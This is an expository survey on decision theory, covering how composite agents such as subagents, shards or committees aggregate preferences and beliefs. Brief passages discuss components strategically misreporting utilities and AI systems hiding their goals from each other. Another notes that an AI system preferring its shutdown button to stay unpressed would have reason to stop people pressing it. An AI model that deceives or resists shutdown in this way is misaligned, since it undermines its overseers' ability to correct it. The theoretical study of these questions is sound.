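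Economists had a similar debate decades earlier, and the standard reference is Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), which finds the argument compelling, Machina objects that money pumps assume consequentialism, here meaning that an agent, at each later choice, considers only what can still happen. Someone who rejects independence already denies that one branch of a lottery should be judged without regard to the others, so the money pump assumes much of what it is meant to prove. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also argues that the dynamic argument fails. If an agent values certain prospects for their own sake, and not merely for their possible outcomes, its later choices do not show that it is irrational.

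These replies show that an agent can violate independence without being exploited, provided that it carries out its plans. Whether a composite agent will carry them out depends on how it works. A designer can make a household robot store the result of a coin flip and act on it. In a learned agent, the subagent that lost the flip may still influence the next decision, so the agreement holds only if something in the agent enforces it.

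One of Garrabrant's critics tried to defend independence by describing the outcomes more fully. If "Boston after a failed application" and "Boston with no application" count as different outcomes, the couple can have an ordinary utility function that ranks Atlanta above Boston only after a failure. But this violates Pareto indifference instead. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the application itself, so the couple would be changing their weights with the circumstances, as the household robot did when guests came. An agent that values the fairness of a coin flip when none of its components does also violates Pareto indifference. If the components themselves value fairness, as people may with Peitler's public coin flip, a weighted sum can favour the flip without violating any premise.

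### Compromise within a weighted sum

Ngo's cake example depends on linear utilities, but few people value the hundredth cake as much as the first. Suppose each component's utility is the square root of its number of cakes. With equal weights, the even split scores √50 + √50 = 14.14, while giving all 100 cakes to either component scores 10. The whole therefore prefers the even split while still satisfying independence. The table compares sums of utilities, with weights of 1, to geometric averages, with weights of 1/2.

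| Option | Linear, sum | Linear, geometric | Square root, sum | Square root, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to one component | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Even split | 100 | 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 |
| Coin flip for everything | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Curved utilities resolve the problem in the cake example wherever the components really have diminishing returns. One commenter on Ngo's post expected this to be usual because realistic agents have more complicated preferences than a linear taste for cake. Lee and colleagues, including Ngo, later used logarithmic utility, which is also curved, in their model of neural networks. Adding such utilities leads to logarithmic pooling.

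Diamond's objection remains unanswered. In the third column, a coin flip for everything still scores 10, the same as either extreme, because an indivisible prize cannot be shared. A designer also cannot make a component's utility curved just to get a compromise, because the curve represents how the component ranks lotteries. A component that is indifferent between 50 cakes and an even chance of 100 has a linear utility.

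Another commenter argued that agents with linear utilities should not want a compromise. Suppose that a budget buys 110 cakes for whichever of Alice and Bob is cheaper to supply and 100 for the other, and that each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Each expects 52.5 cakes if they always split the budget, and 55 if they always spend it all on the cheaper one. Both would therefore agree in advance to spend it all on the cheaper one, and maximizing the equally weighted sum of their utilities leads to the same choice. The work and play components gain in the same way when they trade winter hours for summer ones.

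Ngo accepted the argument for ideal bargainers but thought it would break down under slightly less ideal conditions. Each party has a reason to misstate its costs during negotiations. A party that learns it will never be the cheaper one has a reason to leave. One of Alice's allies could also divert Bob's share of the resources to her by offering to sell the coalition cheap pies that only Alice may eat.

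### Honest reports

The first of these worries leads to a separate complaint about weighted sums. Someone who builds a whole from existing agents has to find out their utilities, and often the only way is to ask. Suppose a work component and a play component report their utilities for three plans, and the whole picks the plan with the highest total:

| Plan | Work | Play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
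| X | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

If both components report honestly, the whole picks Z. But if the work component reports a utility of 0 for Z, the total for Z falls to 0.6 and the whole picks X, which work likes best. Requiring every report to run from 0 to 1 does not prevent this, because the false report also runs from 0 to 1. If the play component responds by reporting 0 for both X and Z, then X and Y tie at 1. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the expected utility is 0.5 for work and 0.55 for play, and both would have done better if both had been honest.

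Ngo therefore wants components to agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest. His suggestions include giving each component its own type of decision, picking a component at random to make each decision, voting between two options, and letting one component choose which other component decides. His favourite illustration is cake-cutting, where one person cuts and the other chooses a piece. Even here, the cutter can gain by acting strategically. Suppose Alice likes chocolate and vanilla equally, and Bob likes only vanilla. If Alice separates the flavours, Bob takes the vanilla half and she gets half the cake. If she knows Bob's taste, she can offer him a piece with slightly more than half of the vanilla and keep nearly three quarters of the cake.

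Drawing a component at random and letting it decide makes such tactics useless, because the drawn component gets what it asks for. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite a 1977 result by Allan Gibbard that essentially singles out this rule, called random dictatorship, among random procedures that reward honesty. They recommend it for Diamond's problem as well, where it gives each person an equal chance.

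However, random dictatorship can go against a preference that all the components share. Suppose one plan is worth 1 to the work component and 0 to the play component, another is worth 0 to work and 1 to play, and a third is worth 0.9 to each. Neither component would pick the third plan, so if each is equally likely to decide, both have an expected utility of 0.5, even though the third plan would give them 0.9. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey use a different Pareto condition, which requires the whole to choose one option more often than another if every party would. Random dictatorship meets this condition even here, because neither component would ever choose the third plan.

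For decisions about values, Ngo favours having the components vote, with each option's chance of being chosen equal to its share of the votes. Two components can then agree to move their votes to the third plan. Ngo admits that this also encourages them to start from extreme positions to win concessions. More generally, he is willing to give up some efficiency. He compares the components to a married couple who each control certain decisions. The spouses will sometimes work against each other, and one spouse with full power could in principle do better for both, but neither would trust the other with that power.

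In the discussion of Ngo's post, Wei Dai proposed that two AI systems could get around the problem of trust by jointly supervising the construction of a successor to one of them, so that both know exactly what code it runs. Ngo answered that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, because inspecting a neural network that nobody can interpret does not reveal its goals. He added that a system could change itself to make a convenient lie true, for instance by becoming furious whenever it gets no cake. Wei Dai suggested that the parties could base the merger on records of how each system was trained, and that advanced systems might learn to reveal their internals to each other under agreed conditions. Ngo doubted that one system could reliably work out the goals of another that is equally intelligent and is trying to hide them.

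Misreporting does not count against the theorem, which describes a whole that already has preferences and does not require anyone to report a utility. It does matter for how such a whole could form. In a learned agent, misreporting could arise even if no component intends to deceive. If the shard with the highest bid controls the action, and controlling the action brings reinforcement, training could favour shards whose bids exaggerate their stakes.

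## Gaps in the preferences of the whole

Geometric aggregation keeps completeness and gives up independence, but a whole can instead keep independence and leave some pairs of options unranked. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Completeness can fail in a composite agent even if every component can rank all the options, because the agent may have no way to settle disagreements between components. A shard may also be unable to rank all the options itself.

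### Preferring only what every component accepts

Suppose the household robot finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when both its components do. It then prefers a fast, tidy job (A) to a fast, messy one (B) and to a slow, tidy one (C), and it prefers both B and C to a slow, messy one (D). It does not rank B against C, because the speed component prefers B and the tidiness component prefers C.

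The robot satisfies semistrong Pareto by definition, and therefore Pareto indifference. It also inherits transitivity from its components. If each finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then each finds x at least as good as z. It inherits independence too, because mixing two lotteries with a third does not change how any component ranks them.

The drawback is that many pairs go unranked. If each component is equally likely to favour either option in a pair, independently of the others, two components will agree on about half of all pairs, and ten will agree on about one in 512.

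An unranked pair differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option would break a tie but may leave the pair unranked. Let B+ be a fast job that leaves the house slightly less messy than B does, with utility 1 for speed and 0.1 for tidiness. The robot prefers B+ to B. If it were indifferent between B and C, transitivity would make it prefer B+ to C as well. But the tidiness component still prefers C, so the robot does not rank B+ against C either. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

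The robot also violates continuity as defined for Harsanyi's theorem. B lies between A and D, but every mixture of A and D gives the two components equal expected utilities, so none is exactly as good as B. Theorems about incomplete preferences therefore use a different version of the axiom. Suppose one sequence of lotteries approaches x and another approaches y. If each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then x is at least as good as y. The robot satisfies this version.

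### Committees with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used agents of this kind to model systems with incomplete preferences. His example is a committee that chooses a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. The committee therefore refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, whereas an indifferent agent would accept either swap. The committee never pays to trade its way back to the pizza it started with, yet no utility function over pizzas describes its preferences.

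Wentworth argues that if preferences over finitely many options contain no cycles, they match those of some committee that requires unanimity. The smallest number of members that works is the order dimension of the ranking. The robot's ranking of A, B, C and D needs two members, because a single member with complete preferences would leave no gap.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can therefore be evidence about its components. The robot that maximises 2u1 + u2 behaves the same whether we divide it into speed and tidiness or into speed and approval. Under unanimity, however, a committee of speed and tidiness leaves B and C unranked, while a committee of speed and approval prefers B, because speed prefers B and approval gives both the same utility. But adding approval to the committee of speed and tidiness changes nothing, because approval accepts whatever the other two accept.

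Wentworth mainly applies this to systems whose preferences depend on their history. The traders in a market never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so two markets with the same prices but different distributions of wealth can hold different portfolios. Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour also resembles the choices of a committee. *Why Subagents?* leaves uncertainty aside, but economists have worked out the case with known probabilities.

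### Sets of utility functions

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, represent each party's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. A party finds lottery x at least as good as lottery y if x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every function in the set. Preferences have this form exactly when they are reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself), are transitive, and satisfy independence and the modified continuity axiom. A party with complete preferences needs only one function.

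Suppose the components and the whole all have preferences of this kind, and semistrong Pareto holds. Then, under a technical condition, every function in the whole's set is a constant plus a weighted sum of utility functions, one from each component's set, with nonnegative weights. Both the weights and the functions chosen from the components' sets can differ for each function in the whole's set.

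If each component's set consists of the weighted averages of finitely many functions, Harsanyi's original theorem gives the result. Each of these functions can be treated as a separate component with complete preferences. Each function in the whole's set then satisfies semistrong Pareto with respect to them, so by the theorem it is a weighted sum of them with nonnegative weights. The terms from one component add up to a multiple of a weighted average of its functions, and that average belongs to the component's set.

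The robot that requires unanimity has the largest possible set. It contains every weighted sum of speed and tidiness whose weights are zero or more and not both zero. A robot with a smaller set has fewer gaps. Suppose its set contains only 2u1 + u2, u1 + 2u2 and their averages. It still does not rank B against C, because B scores 2 and C scores 1 on the first function, while B scores 1 and C scores 2 on the second. But it prefers B to a 40 per cent chance of C with D otherwise, which scores only 0.4 on the first function and 0.8 on the second. Under unanimity, the tidiness component would block that preference.

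Pareto indifference is a much weaker condition when the components have gaps in their preferences, because they are then rarely indifferent. Danan and colleagues illustrate this with numbers that also fit the household robot. The speed component has the same utilities as before. The tidiness component is undecided between its usual utilities for the four jobs, (1, 0, 1, 0), and the utilities (−1, 0, 1, 0), as if it suspected that a fast job looks tidy only because the robot has hidden the mess. The whole has the utilities (4, 1, 1, 0), which include a bonus when both goals succeed.

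When its components were decided, this robot violated Pareto indifference by preferring a coin flip between A and D to a coin flip between B and C. The tidiness component is no longer indifferent between these coin flips. No two different lotteries leave both components indifferent, so the robot satisfies Pareto indifference trivially. Its utility equals speed plus twice the usual tidiness function minus the suspicious one. The tidiness component therefore counts both for and against an option, which Danan and colleagues show is possible in general under Pareto indifference alone. Semistrong Pareto still excludes this robot, because both components find the coin flip between B and C at least as good as the one between A and D, which the robot prefers.

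Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, object that even semistrong Pareto lets the whole hold any sufficiently small set of utility functions. Suppose the set of each of the robot's two components contains all the weighted averages of speed and tidiness. The whole may then adopt speed as its only utility function, in which case it will prefer B to C although neither component does.

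To fix this, they add a condition they call Pareto*, which says that if no component finds x at least as good as y, the whole must not either. It applies in cases such as when some components prefer y and the rest cannot decide. In the example, neither component finds either of B and C at least as good as the other, so the whole must leave the pair unranked.

Kurata and Nakamura assume that there are two outcomes, such as A and D, that every function of every component ranks the same way. They prove that Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each component's set, the whole's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. The weights must be zero or more, and not all zero. If semistrong Pareto also holds and all the components have the same set, the whole must have that set too, apart from changes of scale.

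This preserves the components' shared indecision but has little effect on disagreements between decided components. If speed and tidiness each have one utility function, there is only one way to pick a function for each, and a single weighted sum satisfies the condition. The whole may then prefer B to C, prefer C to B, or leave them unranked.

### Absolute priority

A whole can rank every pair and still violate continuity, by giving one component absolute priority. Suppose the robot always chooses the lottery with the better chance of a fast job and considers tidiness only to break ties. It satisfies strong Pareto, transitivity and independence, and it prefers B to C and C to D. But no mixture of B and D is exactly as good as C, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a fast job beats a certainty of a tidy one. No finite weights produce this behaviour. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025),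 in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recommend such a priority for instructions to shut down, so that no gain on a task could outweigh them. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a form of Harsanyi's theorem that covers these agents as well as agents with gaps. They assume transitivity and independence, and replace each numerical utility with a table of numbers, which in Harsanyi's theorem has a single entry. Within a row, earlier entries have absolute priority over later ones, and one table is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in every row. With finitely many components, strong Pareto and one further condition, the whole's table is the sum of the components' tables. The further condition is that if one component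 cannot compare x with y, the whole may not find x at least as good as y, even if all the other components do.

### Trading into a worse position

A composite agent can thus respect its components' agreement and still have gaps in its preferences, but these gaps may leave it worse off. In the money-pump argument against gaps, which Gustafsson discusses among his defences of the axioms, the robot starts with B+ and a trader offers it C in exchange. The robot has no preference between B+ and C, so it may accept. The trader then offers B for C, and the robot may accept for the same reason. It ends up with B, although it prefers B+.

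Wentworth's committee avoids this loss because it refuses any trade that a member opposes, but the same rule makes it miss gains. Suppose the committee starts with B, and the trader will first offer C for B and then B+ for C. The speed component vetoes the first trade, so the committee keeps B, although the two trades together would have given it B+.

Wentworth later concluded that missed gains of this kind undermine his earlier position. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine that they share a pizza and have these utilities:

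| Topping | David Lorell | John Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can gain by signing a contract to give up their vetoes.

The terms depend on which offers they expect. Suppose that on 20 evenings out of 100 they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 80 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both always give up their vetoes, David's total utility falls from 260 to 220. But suppose John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/4. Then 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and, on average, 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays at 80,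 so the net effect is to replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. David's expected total rises from 260 to 280 and John's from 120 to 140.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever the whole prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They show that if no such trio exists, a utility function describes the whole's choices, with the remaining gaps treated as ties. They conclude that components have an incentive to keep making contracts until the whole maximises a single utility function.

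They present this as an intuitive argument and list several weaknesses. The members ignore future offers while trading but anticipate them when they sign the contract. This difference makes sense if a designer or training process adjusts short-sighted members in advance. Members who expect different offers may not find terms that suit both, though they might be able to add bets or insurance. Bargaining can also break down. As with other agreements between components, something must hold John to the contract when the anchovy pizza arrives.

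### Thornley's reply

Earlier in 2023, Thornley had criticised the common claim that "coherence theorems" show that capable agents must maximise expected utility. Writers on AI risk often cite theorems to show that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness. One critic accepted the mathematics but thought the criticism unfair, because English summaries of theorems usually leave out some of the premises.

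Money-pump arguments depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses when it has no preference. Thornley proposes a policy that blocks the pump against incomplete preferences, in which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. A robot that has traded B+ for C then refuses to trade C for B, because B is worse than B+. Refusing does not go against its preferences, because it does not rank B against C.

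Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that the veto is only one way for an agent with gaps to choose. If the robot has B and knows that it can get B+ through C, it can make both trades without filling any gap. If it cannot foresee the second offer, it does not know that it is missing anything and has no reason to change its preferences. If the second offer comes with probability 1/2, accepting C gives the robot an even chance of B+ or C, with expected utilities of 0.5 for speed and 0.55 for tidiness. Keeping B gives 1 for speed and 0 for tidiness, so the components disagree and neither option is dominated.

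Thornley has a practical reason to defend gaps. An AI system that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed has a reason to stop people from pressing it, and one with the opposite preference has a reason to get it pressed. A system with a suitable gap might do neither, though the gap may not last if Wentworth and Lorell are right.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turns Thornley's policy into a formal rule. The agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks one that none of the others strictly dominated earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end of a decision problem never adopts a dominated plan, even when it does not know what will happen.

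Critics replied that such rules fill the gaps anyway, either gradually or all at once when the agent picks its plan. For example, suppose the robot knows that it will choose between B and C today and between B+ and C tomorrow, and that each component adds up its utilities over the two days. B followed by C gives totals of 1 for speed and 1 for tidiness. C followed by B+ gives 1 and 1.1, so the robot must reject the first plan, although B today and C tomorrow would each be acceptable on its own. Each of the three remaining plans maximises some weighted sum of the components' utilities. By the supporting-line argument, the same holds for any undominated plan if the robot can also choose between plans at random. The robot therefore acts, across all the choices it foresees, as if it had fixed weights.

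Petersen replies by distinguishing the plan an agent picks from the plans it could acceptably have picked. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still does not prefer hay to water. The robot likewise had three acceptable plans at the start, while a robot with fixed weights would usually have had one.

The difference can also show in behaviour when unforeseen options appear. Petersen proves that, for agents who choose without uncertain events, the rule fills no gaps if no new options appear. If new options appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the rule can fill the gaps, however many choices the agent makes. So an agent can keep some gaps without pursuing dominated plans, but Petersen's results do not establish whether a learned agent will.

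### What shards and training might do

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, expects a wide range of shard-based minds to come to maximise expected utility. Turner's example is an agent with one shard for dogs and another for diamonds. The dog-shard makes the agent daydream about dogs at work, so the agent ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have had. Turner argues that, given time and the ability to modify themselves, the shards would adopt a way of deciding that avoids this waste.

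Turner calls this a fairly mild claim, because the shards would choose the utility function to serve their existing values. If they could foresee that a function would make the agent fill half the universe with crude imitations of dogs, they would reject it. They would also focus on becoming coherent in the situations they expect to meet. A critic asked whether shards might pick a bad function by mistake, since they may not be very intelligent, and whether competition might force them to choose before they were ready.

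Turner's argument gives shards a reason to stop wasting opportunities. But Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule also prevent waste, so shards could act on this reason without forming complete preferences. They would need a further reason to settle on one utility function, such as the simplicity of using it in unforeseen situations. They would also have to be able to bargain, and many may not be.

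Training may push towards completeness more directly. Developers often train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, the people comparing them usually have to pick an answer even when they find the two incomparable. They may pick differently the next time and so look inconsistent. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Since any two scores are comparable, the people's gaps disappear from the training signal. The trained system may still have gaps of its own, but forced choices alone will not reveal them. To tell a gap from a tie in tests of completeness in language models, such as those in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), an experimenter has to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice becomes reliable.

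## Components that disagree about the facts

In every lottery considered so far, all the components accept the same probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem depends on this agreement, as Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Components that make their own forecasts can differ in what they expect as well as in what they want, and then whether a given behaviour satisfies the Pareto condition may depend on what they believe.

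The household robot that puts tidiness first when guests come violated Pareto indifference when a coin flip decided whether they would. It preferred plan Q (a slow, tidy job if guests come and a fast, messy one if they do not) to plan P (the reverse). If there is no coin, the components may disagree about how likely guests are. Say the speed component puts the probability at 1/3 and the tidiness component puts it at 2/3. The speed component then expects a fast job with probability 1/3 under P and 2/3 under Q, and the tidiness component expects a tidy job with the same probabilities. Both components now prefer Q, and so does the robot.

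Economists use subjective expected utility theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage axiomatized in 1954, to describe agents with their own forecasts. Such an agent ranks plans instead of lotteries. A plan assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as guests or no guests. The agent has a utility for each outcome and a probability for each state, and it ranks plans by their expected utility. The utility of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

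### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Suppose the robot as a whole must also have preferences of this kind, with one utility function u and one probability q that guests will come, and that it must satisfy Pareto indifference. Plans can be mixed just as lotteries can, and each party values a mixture at the average of its parts, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to plans. The robot's valuation of a plan is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the components' valuations, with weights a1 and a2, where each component uses its own forecast. Sorting the terms by state gives two equations for the value of a job:

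- With guests, qu = (1/3)a1u1 + (2/3)a2u2 + a constant.
- Without guests, (1 − q)u = (2/3)a1u1 + (1/3)a2u2 + a constant.

Both left-hand sides are multiples of the same function u, so speed and tidiness must have the same relative weight in both equations. The ratio of speed's weight to tidiness's is a1:2a2 with guests and 2a1:a2 without them, so a1 or a2 must be zero. If a2 is zero, dividing one equation by the other gives q = 1/3. The robot then has the speed component's forecast and either its values or, if a1 is negative, their exact opposite. Strong Pareto requires both weights to be positive, so no robot of this kind satisfies it.

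The general result comes from Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993, journal version 1995). If the components' utilities are affinely independent, Pareto indifference requires the whole to adopt one component's beliefs and give zero weight to any component with different beliefs. If three of five components share a forecast, the whole can adopt that forecast and add up their three utilities, but it must ignore the other two components. If the components' probabilities are affinely independent, the whole must adopt one component's values, or their opposite. Mongin calls these outcomes dictatorships.

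In most of these cases, no rule satisfies strong Pareto. When the utilities are independent, a rule exists only if all the beliefs are the same. When the beliefs are independent, a rule exists only if all the utilities are the same apart from scale. For example, if both of the robot's components cared only about speed, the sum of their valuations would describe an agent that wants speed and puts the chance of guests at 1/2.

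The difficulty remains even if the whole's preferences have gaps. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, starts from a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues about agents that each have a set of probabilities. Such an agent finds one plan at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the set. Semistrong Pareto then requires the whole's set to lie within the overlap of the sets of all components with positive weight. If the speed component's estimates run from 20 to 55 per cent and the tidiness component's from 45 to 80, the whole can use estimates between 45 and 55. If the ranges are instead 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, they don't overlap, so one component must have zero weight.

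Nakamura extends this to agents that find some probabilities more plausible than others, and proves that the components' most plausible probabilities must overlap. If one component's most plausible estimate is exactly 50 per cent and another's is exactly 51, they cannot both have positive weight, however uncertain each is.

The impossibility is much less damaging if approximate respect for agreement is enough. Suppose the robot uses its weights of 2 and 1 with a forecast of 50.5 per cent, while its components are certain of 50 and 51 per cent. Each component's utilities run from 0 to 1, so half a percentage point changes its expected gain from switching plans by at most 0.01. If both components prefer one plan, the robot can value that plan at most 0.03 below its rival, which is 1 per cent of the range of the robot's utility. Nascimento's stability theorem covers plans as well as lotteries,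 and it puts the robot's valuations within 0.015 of a weighted sum of the components' valuations. The impossibility becomes serious only when components disagree a lot about something that matters to them.

### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell respect the components' agreement even when their forecasts conflict, and give up the fixed weights instead. They write about a robot that serves two principals, but the mathematics is the same for two components. In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot can give it to one of them or split it in half. Each has utility 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

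An even split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

No robot with fixed weights can carry out the bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Once the cake is on the table, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits it if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Alice would then get at most half a cake at 1/3, and Bob at most half at 2/3, so one of them could not expect more than 20.

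The right weights follow from the Polytope Lemma, by which an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities. The lemma still holds if each party calculates its expectation from its own beliefs. For the cake, the sum is

w1(0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Alice's utility if green) + w2(0.1 × Bob's utility if red + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green).

The robot's choice about a red cake affects only the terms for red, so the robot should maximise 0.9w1 times Alice's utility plus 0.1w2 times Bob's. If the weights start out equal, their ratio is 9:1 after a red cake. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, so Alice gets it all. After a green cake the ratio is 1:9, and Bob gets it all.

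In general, the robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the robot's observations, given the robot's actions. It also uses each party's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that party. Suppose a second cake arrives, and one party again gives 90 per cent to red while the other gives 90 per cent to green. Two red cakes make the weights 81:1, while a red one and a green one bring them back to 1:1. A party that gave probability zero to something that happens loses all its weight permanently. When all parties have the same beliefs, their weights shrink by the same factor, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are a special case.

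A disagreement does not always lead to a bet. If Alice and Bob were only 60 per cent sure of their colours, a red cake would shift the weights to 3:2. Giving it all to Alice would then score 90, while splitting it would score 100, so the robot would split every cake. Each of them would expect only 18 from the bet.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, observes that the rule resembles Bayesian updating algebraically. But where a Bayesian agent puts more trust in a hypothesis that predicted well, Critch's rule gives the party that predicted well more of what it wants. The rule also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has not changed its mind as a result. Otherwise, Alice might take Bob's eagerness to bet on green as a reason to revise her own beliefs.

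The betting robot escapes Mongin's theorem because its utility for an outcome depends on the state. It ranks "all to Alice" above an even split when the cake is red and below it when the cake is green. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, shows that a weighted sum always satisfies the Pareto conditions if the whole's utilities may depend on the state. He does not think this resolves the paradox, because the whole's choices then no longer determine its beliefs. Doubling the probability of red relative to green and halving the utilities of all outcomes under red would leave every choice the same. Mongin also tries a theory in which utilities may depend on the state but the probabilities are inferred from what the agent would prefer if it held certain other beliefs. Dictatorship then returns, at least for states where the components' values are diverse enough.

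Another problem is that respect for unanimity can conflict with statewise dominance, the principle that a plan is better if its result is better in every state (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017, *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*). Before the cake arrives, a robot with weights of 1/2 each gives an even split a score of 20, and gives "all to Alice, whatever the colour" and "all to Bob, whatever the colour" 15 each. The bet always ends with all the cake going to Alice or all of it going to Bob, so the robot ranks the even split above either result, but it still prefers the bet, which scores 27.

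### Agreement for conflicting reasons

One can also deny that the agreement on the bet deserves any respect. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country with an old way of life, whose citizens all favour building a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of them expect the neighbour's products and people to pour in and sweep the old ways aside, which they would welcome. The others expect just enough traffic to make life a little easier while the old ways survive, which is what they want.

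Mongin calls this unanimity spurious and holds that it gives an outside observer no reason to build. A preference is not a reason by itself, so the observer must rely on the citizens' reasons, and these contradict each other. Spurious unanimity arises whenever two parties rank two outcomes in opposite ways and disagree about which of two events is more likely, because both will favour a plan that gives each its preferred outcome in the event it thinks more likely.

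An agreement can be genuine even when the parties disagree about the facts. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose counting an agreement if all the parties would still want the change under some single shared belief. In their example, Agnes thinks her business idea has a 90 per cent chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at 30 per cent and is willing to invest, because a success would earn him five times what a failure would cost. The deal counts, since they would both want it whether the shared belief was 30 per cent or 90. The cake bet does not count, because Alice prefers it to an even split only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

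The 2004 paper by Gilboa and colleagues restricts the Pareto condition further, to plans whose results depend only on events to which all members assign the same probability. This condition implies that the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and that its probabilities are a weighted arithmetic average of the members' probabilities (linear pooling). If the robot weights both forecasts equally, its probability of guests is 1/2, the average of 1/3 and 2/3.

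### A duel, before and after the news

Linear pooling works less well once the members learn something. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows this with an example adapted from the 2004 paper. Two gentlemen are considering a duel, and there are three possible states. The first gentleman would win in state 1, where he is stronger. The second would win in state 2, where he is stronger, and in state 3, where he has a superior weapon. Not fighting has utility 0 for both, and only the first gentleman is afraid of dying. The group's utilities are the plain averages of theirs, and the table gives two ways of forming the group's beliefs. Under geometric pooling, the group multiplies the members' probabilities for each state, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to one.

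| | First wins | Second wins | Beliefs about states 1, 2, 3 | Value of duel | Beliefs after the news | Value of duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Group, linear | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric | 0.5 | −2 | 0.51, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

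At first both gentlemen want to fight because each expects to win. Under either method, the group opposes the duel. Then everyone learns that there is no superior weapon, which rules out state 3. If the linear group updates its own earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 becomes 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and the duel is worth about 0.08, so the group should now favour it. But if the linear group averages the gentlemen's updated beliefs, it gets 0.72 and still opposes the duel. The geometric group gets the same answer whichever way it updates.

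The first gentleman had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second only 0.3. When they update, each divides his remaining probabilities by the probability he gave the news. In a product, the two divisions form a common factor that disappears when the group rescales, but in an average they do not cancel. Updating the old average by Bayes' rule amounts to averaging the new beliefs with weights of 3:1, which gives the first gentleman more influence because he predicted better. The weights shift as they did in the cake bet, except that they now apply to forecasts instead of wishes. A group could make this shift only if it kept a record of past predictions. In Dietrich's setting, the group's preferences depend only on its members' present preferences, which contain no such record.

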